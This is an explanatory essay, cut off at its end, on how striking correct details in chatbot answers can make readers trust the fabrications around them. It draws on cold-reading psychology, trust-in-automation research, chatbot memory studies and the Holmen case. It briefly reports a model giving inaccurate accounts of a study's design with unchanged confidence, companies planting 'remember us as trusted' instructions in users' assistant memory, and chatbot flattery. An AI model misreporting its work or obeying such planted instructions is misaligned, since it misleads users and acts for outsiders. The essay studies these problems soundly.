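# How striking correct details affect trust in unreliable AI answers

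## Cold reading, hits and well-calibrated trust

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in fluent prose, and part of what they write is false. A false answer can contain a true detail, occasionally one so specific that the reader cannot see how a system that got the rest wrong could have produced it. Psychology and computer science give reasons both to expect and to doubt that such details make people believe the false material around them.

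Take an invented case. Anna is about to start work with a man called Tomas Reyle, and she asks a chatbot who he is. It answers:

> Tomas Reyle is a civil engineer from Graz. He trained in Lyon, led the repair of two railway bridges after the floods of 2013, and paid a fine in 2019 for falsifying a safety inspection. In his spare time he restores antique accordions.

Reyle does restore accordions. He told Anna so over lunch, and it is the only thing she knows about him. The rest of the answer is wrong. He is an accountant from Linz who has never trained in Lyon, repaired a bridge or paid a fine. Few people restore accordions, so it seems to Anna that the system must have found the right man. Does she now believe that he falsified an inspection, and does she believe it more firmly than she would have if the answer had not mentioned accordions? The comparison matters because she might have believed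 a fluent answer even without the correct detail.

A similar case happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the data protection group that took up his complaint, the chatbot described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received 21 years in prison. None of that was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. It is unclear how ChatGPT came to produce the answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Holmen knew the story was false, but he was afraid that other people might believe it because they think there is no smoke without fire. His case shows that real chatbot answers can mix correct personal details with serious falsehoods, but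 it isn't evidence that anyone believed them.

### Hits, misses and readings

A hit is a statement that the person judging it finds correct, and a miss is one that the person finds wrong. Both depend on who is judging, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject. Reyle, reading the answer about himself, would count one hit and five misses. Anna counts one hit and no misses, because she cannot check the other five statements.

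For Anna, the accordions are also a striking detail, which means a specific, correct statement that the reader thinks the speaker could hardly have guessed. "He likes music" would have been a hit but not a striking detail. The reader's impression can be mistaken. The detail may be lucky, meaning a plausible guess that happened to be true, or leaked, meaning that it reached the system by a route the reader overlooks, such as a message Anna typed last week. The bridges and the fine are examples of fabrication, which is false content that an AI system presents as fact. Much of the literature calls this hallucination.

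Discussions of psychics and mediums often refer to hits and misses, and also to cold reading, which means seeming to know a stranger by using likely guesses, vague statements and the stranger's own reactions. For example, a medium on a television stage might ask, "Who's Margaret?" If the medium is addressing a block of 67 people who each know 150 others, they have about 10,000 acquaintances between them, and it would be odd if none were called Margaret. The medium drops the names that nobody recognizes and builds on the one that somebody does.

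Hot reading gets the same effect from information secretly gathered beforehand. The American evangelist Peter Popoff knew so much about the people in his audiences because his wife was reading him details from their prayer cards through an earpiece. Investigators working with the magician James Randi showed this in 1986 using a radio scanner.

A Barnum statement is a description that fits most people but that the listener takes to be about them in particular, such as "You can be unsure of yourself among people you hardly know." The psychologists Bertram Forer and Ray Hyman did the classic work on why people find Barnum statements and cold readings convincing.

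The comparison with chatbots is useful but inexact. A medium's client hears statements about his or her own life and, thinking calmly, could judge whether most of them were true, whereas Anna can check only one of the statements in her answer. The client also gives the medium feedback throughout the reading, while Anna got her whole answer from a single question.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

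The most widely used account of trust in machines predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a human or machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as leaving the autopilot on or adopting a chatbot's answer.

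Lee and See connect the two with a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Anna believes that the system was right about the accordions. She forms the attitude that it is dependable about people, intends to treat its answer as a background check, and asks her manager to keep Reyle off her project. Trust, in Lee and See's phrase, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", since other things can interfere at any step. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

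Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a navigation system that had failed, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their benefit.

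A single level of trust is crude even when it is well chosen, and Lee and See added two refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 40%. A user who puts them at 75% and 70% has noticed which is better but has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions of a system instead of the whole. The same chatbot might be excellent on capital cities and very poor on private individuals, and a user with high functional specificity would trust it only on the capitals. Anna's problem is largely low functional specificity. One hit on a hobby is weak support for a claim about a safety inspection, but she may simply come away thinking that the system is good.

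She may also draw a conclusion about how the system works. Lee and See distinguished three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another. Anna sees performance in the detail about the accordions and infers a process, that the system looked Reyle up. If it did, the claim about the fine probably came from a source too. If the system guessed, or repeated something she had told it, her inference is wrong and the claim about the fine is unsupported.

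Calibration compares a person's trust with the system's real trustworthiness, so someone must be able to judge whether the system's outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, challenge this requirement with the example of a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take with a storm coming. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. There is no good answer to whether the hiker's trust was well calibrated, because "the right path" was never well defined. This objection has little force against Anna's case, since Reyle either paid a fine or did not. It applies more strongly to many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to change jobs.

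### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by observing what they do, and the results can differ. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology undergraduates answer two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the assistant argued against whatever they had chosen. They switched to its answer in 61% of cases, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Yet in a survey, they rated their likelihood of following this assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 on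 a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been right four times.

The students took the survey after seeing the answer to the fifth question, so some of the low rating may be hindsight. The assistant was also right on that question for about half of them, so the 61% includes both good and bad switches. A second experiment removed the hindsight problem by repeating the first without anyone learning the right answers. Students rated the assistant that had been wrong four times as more often incorrect than the one that had been right four times (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but on the last question they followed the two about equally often (89% and 90% of the time). Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether these students could tell a bad assistant from a good one, depending on whether they looked at the survey or the behaviour.

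*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews. Students said they had little trust in AI, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They rated human experts highly but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. The study recorded the students' own accounts of their reliance and did not observe it directly.

Stated trust still has some value as a measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, reported correlations from 0.80 to 0.95. Their participants each worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every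 one. Much of the difference arises because the researchers pooled all the decisions made at each trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the scatter between individual people and decisions.

Trust is worth measuring because it was linked to both kinds of error among the doctors. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. The experiment did not control the doctors' trust, so these are associations, and a third factor, such as a doctor's confidence, could explain some of them.

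A trust score alone is also not enough to tell whether a person has judged well, since high trust in an excellent system is justified. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, gives this as a reason to keep trust and reliance scores separate. It argues that trust should change with the evidence about the system, and that the person's action should fit the risk.

### Overreliance and under-reliance

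The standard measures of overreliance and under-reliance come from an experiment in which the user answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then either switches to it or does not. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only the cases in which the two answers differed, because users who already agree with the AI almost always keep their answer. In these cases, overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that users switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that they do not switch to.

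Suppose a user and an AI disagree on ten two-option questions. The AI is right on six and wrong on four, and the user does the following.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AI right | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Overreliance is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Under-reliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

The user switched on six questions of ten, and the AI was right on six of ten. Her average reliance matches its accuracy exactly, and she might have said that she trusts it about 60% of the time. But only three of her switches were to right answers, and standing firm gave her one more. She ends with four right answers, the same number she had before seeing the AI's answers, whereas switching every time would have given her six. A match on average can hide a complete failure to tell good answers from bad ones, which the two shares reveal.

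Studies measure reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance and 8 under-reliance. Under the older method, a user who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it also counts as overreliant. Adding two such questions to the example raises overreliance from 3 out of 4 to 5 out of 6 (83%), although the AI didn't change the user's answer on either. Newer studies often avoid this by using two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of those where the user is initially wrong and the AI is right (here 3 out of 6, or 50%). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user keeps the right answer, out of those where the user is initially right and the AI is wrong (1 out of 4, or 25%). Comparing percentages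 across studies therefore requires knowing their denominators.

All the measures that track switching need a first answer from the user, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. Anna couldn't have given one, because she had no opinion about Reyle's record until the chatbot supplied it. The nearest measure for her would compare how firmly she believes each of the five false statements with how firmly someone believes them after reading the same answer without the mention of accordions.

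### Four views

Four lines of research give different accounts of how the accordions affect Anna's beliefs. Work on cold reading suggests that a striking hit leads people to trust the speaker more than the rest of the performance deserves. Research on credibility emphasises wording, since specific, confident statements persuade people whether or not the statements are correct. Studies of human-automation trust support the more hopeful view that users notice a system's errors and lower their trust accordingly. Finally, by the rules of probability, a correct detail is evidence in the system's favour if a system that knows the facts is more likely to produce it than one that is guessing.

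## How correct details get into false AI answers

Anna's chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It produces "restores antique accordions" and "paid a fine in 2019" the same way, so Anna can't tell from the wording that only one is based on fact.

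An early error in an answer shapes the rest of it. Suppose the model has almost no information about Reyle but has begun a sentence with "Tomas Reyle is a". The sentence needs an occupation, and "civil engineer" is as plausible as most. The model is then more likely to mention bridges than tax returns, and any scandal in the answer is more likely to involve a safety inspection than a set of accounts. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a whole biography to fit. Repeated requests for the biography produced much the same false story, so asking again would not have exposed the error. But when the researchers asked about the profession alone, in a separate session, the model's answers were inconsistent.

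A true detail can also come just before a false one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but got the year wrong by one and made up the title.

Kalai and colleagues argue that two stages of training lead a model to keep answering when it lacks the information. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that it can learn, but birthdays don't, and a birthday that appears only once is hard to retain. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training should teach it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most of the tests that developers optimise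 for give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". Guessing a random birthday therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a possible mechanism for fabrication in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit leads the model to reply that it has too little information. A well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses this circuit. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to suppress it even though the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. The researchers induced this by activating the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess. A little real information about someone might therefore supply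 a correct detail and also trigger the fabrication around it. This is an inference from the findings, and the researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Five routes for a correct detail

The accordions could have reached Anna's answer in any of five ways.

| Route | What happened | Lucky or leaked | Can Anna see the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely guess | The model needed a hobby to round off the profile | Lucky | No |
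| Echo | Anna mentioned the accordions earlier in the same conversation | Leaked | Yes, if she scrolls up |
| Stored profile | The system saved a note from a conversation last month | Leaked | Only if she opens the list of saved notes |
| Memorised text | The training text included a newspaper article about Reyle | Leaked | No |
| Retrieved page | The system searched the web and found an accordion club's site | Leaked if she overlooks the source | Yes, if the answer links to the page |

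An AI guessing details about a person is very unlikely to be right that they restore accordions. It is much more likely to be right that they hike, have two children or have a degree from the nearest large university. Longer answers also make a lucky guess more likely because they can contain more guesses. If an answer contains ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 65%. A medium who tries out many names on an audience is more likely to get one right for the same reason.

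The model can echo a detail from earlier in the conversation because it receives the whole conversation again with each new message. Anna might have asked for gift ideas for "a new colleague who restores accordions" and, twenty minutes later, asked who Tomas Reyle was. An answer that mentions accordions would be close to cold reading, since she supplied that detail herself. She can easily find her earlier message, but only if she thinks to look.

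The stored profile is closer to hot reading, with saved notes in place of Popoff's prayer cards. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained that ChatGPT's memory feature saved short notes about the user and inserted them, unseen, at the start of every new conversation. When he asked it to tell him something about himself that he might not know, it praised his "natural ability to create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". ChatGPT had only a handful of notes, mostly about his software projects, and had added a few details from them to a Barnum statement. Once he reread the notes, "the illusion instantly fell apart".

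Memor.isation is the hardest route to check, because users cannot search a model's training data. It is also hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-4o may have memorised that Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon, or it may have guessed a university that produces many computer scientists. The other two chatbots named Harvard and MIT, which would also have been reasonable guesses. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that memorisation is a better explanation for facts that many pages repeat than for a private person's hobby, which might appear in only one local article.

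Retrieval is the easiest route to see because many chatbots link to the pages they use, but a link supports only the details on the page. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a similar problem with files that a user had supplied. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave a researcher accurate tables drawn from result files, along with three false or unsupported claims about the study's design. The paper reports that the tone was the same throughout. The researcher noticed inconsistencies and challenged them, and the model admitted the fabrications after a check of the source documents. This was a single session, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

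Lucky and leaked details can look identical to a reader, but a leaked detail may be better evidence that the rest of the answer is correct, depending on where it came from.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Stored profiles can supply many details about a user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their own records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for research. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 stored entries. The conversations that produced these entries included 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages.

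To see who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". They found these in 84 cases (4%) and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. The true share of user requests may be somewhat higher, because this kind of search can miss unusual wording or other languages, and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Still, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a very similar share in a larger set, where 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command. OpenAI tells users on its help pages that they are in control of what ChatGPT remembers, but also that it may save useful details "without you needing to ask".

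Dash and colleagues report that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, mostly about what the user wanted. They used GPT-4o to label the entries. On a sample of 100 entries, its labels for personal data agreed with the researchers' own only 74% of the time on average, so the 28% is a rough estimate.

The memories mostly reflect what users wrote. The researchers describe 84% of them as directly grounded in the user's context, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, and in a long history many ordinary words will match by chance. The share falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory. In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, that another 14% followed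 logically from what they had written, and that 9% had weak support or none.

The inferred notes matter most for striking details. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. If a later answer mentions the band, the user may well find the detail correct but not remember telling the system. Dash and colleagues measured what ChatGPT saved, so their data cannot show how often saved details appeared in later answers or whether users recognised them.

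Checking the saved notes would help Anna, but they may not give her a definite answer. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that a researcher found chatbots sometimes brought back memories that users had deleted. It also describes outsiders' attempts to plant memories. Microsoft's security researchers found that 31 companies had put instructions into "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. A stored profile can therefore contain things that the user never typed.

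### The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer, asked it in August 2024, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" noyb's (2025) complaint to Norway's data protection authority, filed on 20 March, reproduces the answer. In the invented story, the two murdered boys were aged 7 and 10 and were "found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim" in December 2020. The case had supposedly shocked the nation and raised issues of mental health.

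The answer gets Holmen's home town right. It also matches his three sons, though less exactly, because it first calls him the father of two and mentions a third only as the survivor. The complaint calls the age gap in the answer "eerily similar" to the real one. The published version blacks out the real gap, but Holmen told the BBC that the answer was roughly right about it. He was not a public figure, and nobody had ever accused him of an offence.

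Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In its complaint, noyb argued that the answer broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. According to noyb's case log, Ireland's data protection authority had taken the lead by June 2025. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the authority was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

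Nobody has established where the true details came from. They are unlikely to have come from a retrieved web page, because OpenAI says the case concerns a version of ChatGPT from before it added online search. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for people. The details are also unlikely to have come from a stored profile if, as noyb told The Decoder, the memory feature was off.

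The possibility that ChatGPT repeated details Holmen had typed himself is harder to rule out. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, which produced several incorrect stories. The Decoder reports that these exchanges were part of the same chat. Holmen may have typed something about Trondheim or his family, and noyb accepts that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer. Outsiders cannot check this because noyb has released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation.

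Noyb told The Decoder that other accounts could reproduce the false answer. That would count against an echo, because those accounts would not have contained Holmen's earlier messages, but noyb has shared no evidence of it. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but this is only weak evidence for an echo, since ChatGPT had changed by then.

ChatGPT may still have memorised the correct details, since a page about the family could have been in the training data even though Holmen was not well known. When noyb searched newspaper archives, it found no connection between his name and any murder case. This makes confusion with a namesake less likely but does not explain how ChatGPT got his home town. According to noyb, OpenAI does not answer requests for access to the data.

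A model that was only guessing would match Holmen's home town and his three sons roughly once in a thousand tries. This assumes that it picks home towns in proportion to population (about one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim), gives a father three children one time in five, and makes each child a boy half the time. The age gap barely changes the estimate, since three years between brothers is common. Such a match is unlikely for one man asking one question, but a great many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and those who got an uncanny match are the most likely to tell a journalist. Luck could therefore also explain the correct details.

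### How often true and false details mix

Current models still get many hard factual questions wrong or decline to answer them. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall in a range of professional fields. The other 32% includes both refusals and fabrications.

Giving a model documents to work from does not reliably stop it from making up answers, and the results depend heavily on the test. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with questions about people or things that did not exist. Even with the shortest documents, 17 models made up answers to more than a quarter of the questions, and only 7 did so less than 10% of the time. With the longest documents, no model stayed below 10%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with questions about facts that their prompts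 never stated, and found no invented answers in 5,760 responses. The studies used different questions and different sets of models, so neither rate is necessarily typical of chatbots.

Both studies asked about one missing fact at a time, whereas Anna got a paragraph. The best figures for ordinary answers come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart based on real ChatGPT use. With GPT-4o, 12.9% of the factual claims were wrong and the average response contained 6.8 correct ones, which is roughly one wrong claim per response alongside seven right ones. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the error rate was 4.5% and the average number of correct claims was 7.2, or about one wrong claim in every three responses. These models are no longer current, but the comparison shows that as error rates fall, the remaining errors have more true statements around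 them.

The mixture also depends on the subject. Fan and colleagues compared biographies, mainly of lesser-known people, with answers on popular topics in fields such as art and science. They broke each answer into single claims, turned each claim into a question, and checked whether the model's new answers contradicted the original. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, GPT-4o scored 0.974 on the popular topics and 0.927 on the biographies. A model from Mistral scored 0.911 and 0.679. Scores also varied more from claim to claim within a single biography, which suggests that the models were mixing what they could answer consistently with what they had made up. The test measures consistency, not truth, and the models checked their own answers. Even so, the results suggest that questions like Anna's, about people who appear only rarely in the training text, are the most likely to get a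 mixed answer.

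## The view that striking hits earn undeserved trust

Mixed answers do the most harm if their true details make readers trust the rest. Psychics have long assumed that this happens. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) gave thirteen rules for passing as a reader of character, drawing partly on his own experience as a palm reader. The eleventh is to persuade the client that you know one fact you could not have learned by normal means, after which "the client will automatically assume you know all". Anna would be making the same assumption if she believed the claim about the falsified inspection because of the detail about the accordions. Hyman gave the rule as practical advice, without data, so the case for this view depends on other evidence about how people respond to readings.

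### How a cold reading works

A psychic usually starts with a friendly audience. People who think psychics are frauds mostly stay home, and the few who come with a friend are under some pressure to keep quiet. Clients also tend to come for predictable reasons. Hyman wrote that, apart from troublemakers and the merely curious, they want someone to listen to a problem with love, money or health.

The psychic then prepares an excuse. Hyman advises psychics to be modest, to say that the words may not come out quite right, and to ask the client to relate them to her own life. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an overview by Chris Roe for the Society for Psychical Research, quotes a manual that compares the psychic's impressions to jigsaw pieces that the client has to put together. This lets the psychic take credit for statements that fit and blame the client's lack of effort for any that don't.

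Readers also make guesses that sound specific but are likely to be right. Many people own a box of unsorted photographs, some medicine that is long out of date, and a piece of clothing they have never worn. A good reader can narrow the guesses by looking at the client. Hyman retold a magician's story from the 1930s about a woman of around thirty who visited a character reader. She wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and a brand of shoe that was then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader inferred that her husband had recently died and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He guessed that another man had proposed, and that she wanted to accept but felt guilty about marrying so soon. He was right on every point. The story shows how the method works but not how often, because people don't retell the readings that went wrong.

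Some statements can hardly fail. In *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, Rowland describes the "rainbow ruse", which credits the client with a trait and its opposite, such as being rather shy but, in the right mood, the life of the party. Negative questions work similarly. If a psychic asks, "You don't play the piano, do you?", a "no" seems to confirm what the psychic thought, and a "yes" seems to confirm that the psychic sensed a piano.

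Psychics can also make many guesses in quick succession. Psi Encyclopedia cites a critic who counted 72 first names in one show by the medium Rebecca Rosen.

The client then starts to supply details herself. Suppose a psychic mentions a car crash, half as a question, and the client replies that her brother died in one. The psychic says that his shoulder hurts, and she objects that he had head injuries. The psychic agrees that his head and shoulder both hurt, and a little later asks, "It was your brother, wasn't it?" The client supplied the brother and the head injuries, but she may leave thinking the psychic did. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked 75% of the time. Afterwards she told him that she had not said a single word, and praised the reader for knowing so much.

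Clients also remember readings as more accurate than they were. On a Canadian television show one January, a psychic told the host that she was seeing January and that the month must also have some strong connection with him. The host later credited her with working out that his birthday was in January, though she had never mentioned a birthday.

### From a few hits to trust in the whole

The best-known evidence that people give a personality reading too much credit comes from a psychology class. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, asked 39 students to fill in his own questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, personal characteristics and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands. For example,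 students read that they tended to be self-critical and sometimes had serious doubts about past decisions.

The students rated how well the questionnaire tested personality and how well the sketch described them, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). They then marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain.

| Rating | Students giving it to the test | Students giving it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
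| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Students gave both the sketch and the test an average rating of 4.3. On average, they marked about ten of the 13 statements true. Only two students accepted every statement, so at least 14 of the 16 who rated the sketch as perfect did not. The least impressed student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

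Forer concluded that people who agree with enough of the sketch accept all of it, and then also approve of the test that supposedly produced it. Anna does something similar if the correct detail about the accordions convinces her that the chatbot is good at finding out about people.

The hits may have had no effect on how Forer's students rated the test. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relationship with their rating of the test. Forer thought that each student had a threshold beyond which further hits made no difference. However, the students already knew about the test from their lecturer, who had designed it, and they had asked to take it. Forer did not ask for their opinion of it before they read the sketch, and he gave nobody a sketch full of misses for comparison. All but one of the students rated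 the test 4 or 5, so there was also very little variation for the number of hits to explain.

An experiment that Hyman and his students ran in the 1950s shows how much the supposed source matters. They gave Harvard students a stock personality sketch, telling half that it came from an astrological reading and half that it came from a new test, the "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both groups judged the individual statements about equally true, but the group told about the test rated the sketch as a whole significantly higher. The astrology group admitted that the statements were correct but said they would fit anybody.

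The hits were the same in both groups, so hits don't automatically produce trust. People who doubt the source can explain them away. However, the students in the astrology group did so by pointing out how general the statements were, and Anna cannot say that about a detail as specific as antique accordions. A striking detail removes the easiest reason to dismiss a hit. This is probably the best argument for extending the research on Barnum statements to cases like hers, but the experiment did not test it because it included no striking detail.

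People also find a reading more convincing when they believe it is personal. C. R. Snyder and his colleagues at the University of Kansas gave people a stock sketch and asked how well it fitted them. According to Hyman, the typical rating was between 3 and 4 out of 5 when the researchers described the sketch as true of people in general, and about 4.5 when they said it was written for that person. In another of their experiments, people who gave an imaginary astrologer the year and month of their birth rated the sketch higher than people who thought it was generally true, and those who also gave the day rated it higher still, although the extra information did not change the sketch. Chatbot users also supply personal information, and they may overestimate how much the answer depends on it.

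### Why clients supply the meaning

Hyman argued that readings work because of how people normally understand language, not because clients are stupid. Words seldom contain everything a listener needs, so people have to fill the gaps from memory and context to follow even an ordinary conversation. A client who hears a vague or contradictory statement searches her life for something that would make it true, and she usually finds it.

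The process works even when the answers carry no information. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, people described a personal problem and then put yes-or-no questions to a "counsellor" in the next room. A table of random numbers determined the answers, but the typical participant still felt sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving good advice.

People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret a new statement. Hyman and his colleagues gave people a description of a man that made him seem either friendly or mean. Everyone then read the same second description, which included the word "charitable". In a later memory test, those who thought he was friendly were as likely to say they had read "generous", which was not in the description, as "charitable". Those who thought he was mean did not confuse the two words. Hyman suspected that they had taken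 "charitable" to mean that the man gave money away to reduce his taxes. A striking detail might have a similar effect by giving the reader a first impression of the source. If Anna already thinks the chatbot has found the right man, "paid a fine in 2019" may sound to her like something from a public record.

Satisfied clients are therefore poor evidence that a method works, as Hyman discovered. He started reading palms as a teenager without believing in palmistry, but after a few years of success he became a firm believer. Then, at a professional mentalist's suggestion, he told clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and they were just as impressed.

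The psychologist Norman Sundberg gave each of 44 students a fake sketch and a real one, which experienced psychologists had written from the student's own test results. When asked which described them better, 26 students chose the fake. About 22 would have done so by tossing a coin, so the result suggests only that the students could not tell which sketch was theirs. It is weak evidence for Hyman's conclusion that general statements can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

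A common explanation is that clients are impressed because they don't realise how many people a statement fits. Susan Blackmore tested this in a survey of *Daily Telegraph* readers, published in 1997, using facts such as having a cat, a scar on the left knee or a recording of Handel's *Water Music*. Psi Encyclopedia reports that people thought these facts were more likely to be true of others than of themselves, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. It also reports little evidence that clients remember hits better than misses. These findings don't contradict Forer's results, but they make it less clear why his students were so impressed.

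### Chatbots as accidental psychics

As early as 1977, Hyman compared computers with psychics, using the example of Doctor, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what the user typed, turned statements into questions, and replied with stock phrases such as "Please go on" when it found nothing it could use. Hyman called it "a primitive cold reader". Many users refused to believe that no sympathetic human was at the other end.

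In 2023 the comparison was extended into an argument that large language models reproduce the psychic's whole technique. On this view, the audience is self-selected because sceptics rarely use chatbots. Publicity leads users to expect intelligence, and warnings that the technology is new or may "hallucinate" excuse its mistakes in advance. The chatbot's reply seems specific to the user's situation, but it is only a statistically likely response to that kind of message. Users who find it convincing ask more questions and do more to make the answers fit.

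According to the same argument, training makes the problem worse. Developers pay people to rank a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones ranked highly. If the raters are hurried, badly paid and not experts in the subject, they will reward answers that sound right. The developers could have created this deception by accident and been fooled by it themselves, much as Hyman was by palmistry.

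This argument combines two claims, that the models have no real ability to reason and that users misjudge what the models can do. The first claim is now out of date. AI systems have since found new mathematical proofs, including solutions to famous open problems, and users' wishful thinking cannot explain these results, because proof-checking software has confirmed that each step follows from the ones before.

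The claim about users applies to capable systems as well as useless ones, because people can misjudge both. An uneven system may be especially hard to judge. A chatbot can also produce more hits than a psychic, because many of its correct details come from real information. If striking hits do earn undeserved trust, a more capable system could receive more of that trust on the questions it still gets wrong.

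The comparison fits some uses of chatbots better than others, and it fits the flattering "horoscope" that Willison got from ChatGPT very well. Hyman's twelfth rule for psychics is to use flattery at every opportunity. Jones and colleagues ran experiments in which AI models, and sometimes people, tried to change a participant's answer. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success, though this correlation doesn't establish that it changed anyone's mind.

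The comparison with psychics fits factual answers much less well. Psychics avoid statements that could be proved plainly wrong, whereas chatbots often give names, dates and places. Many users can also test the answers, as when a programmer runs the code or a cook tastes the soup. Self-selection was a more plausible part of the explanation when chatbots were new and fewer people used them at work and school. The point about training is a conjecture about how raters behave, not supported by measurements.

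### Belief in predictions attributed to AI

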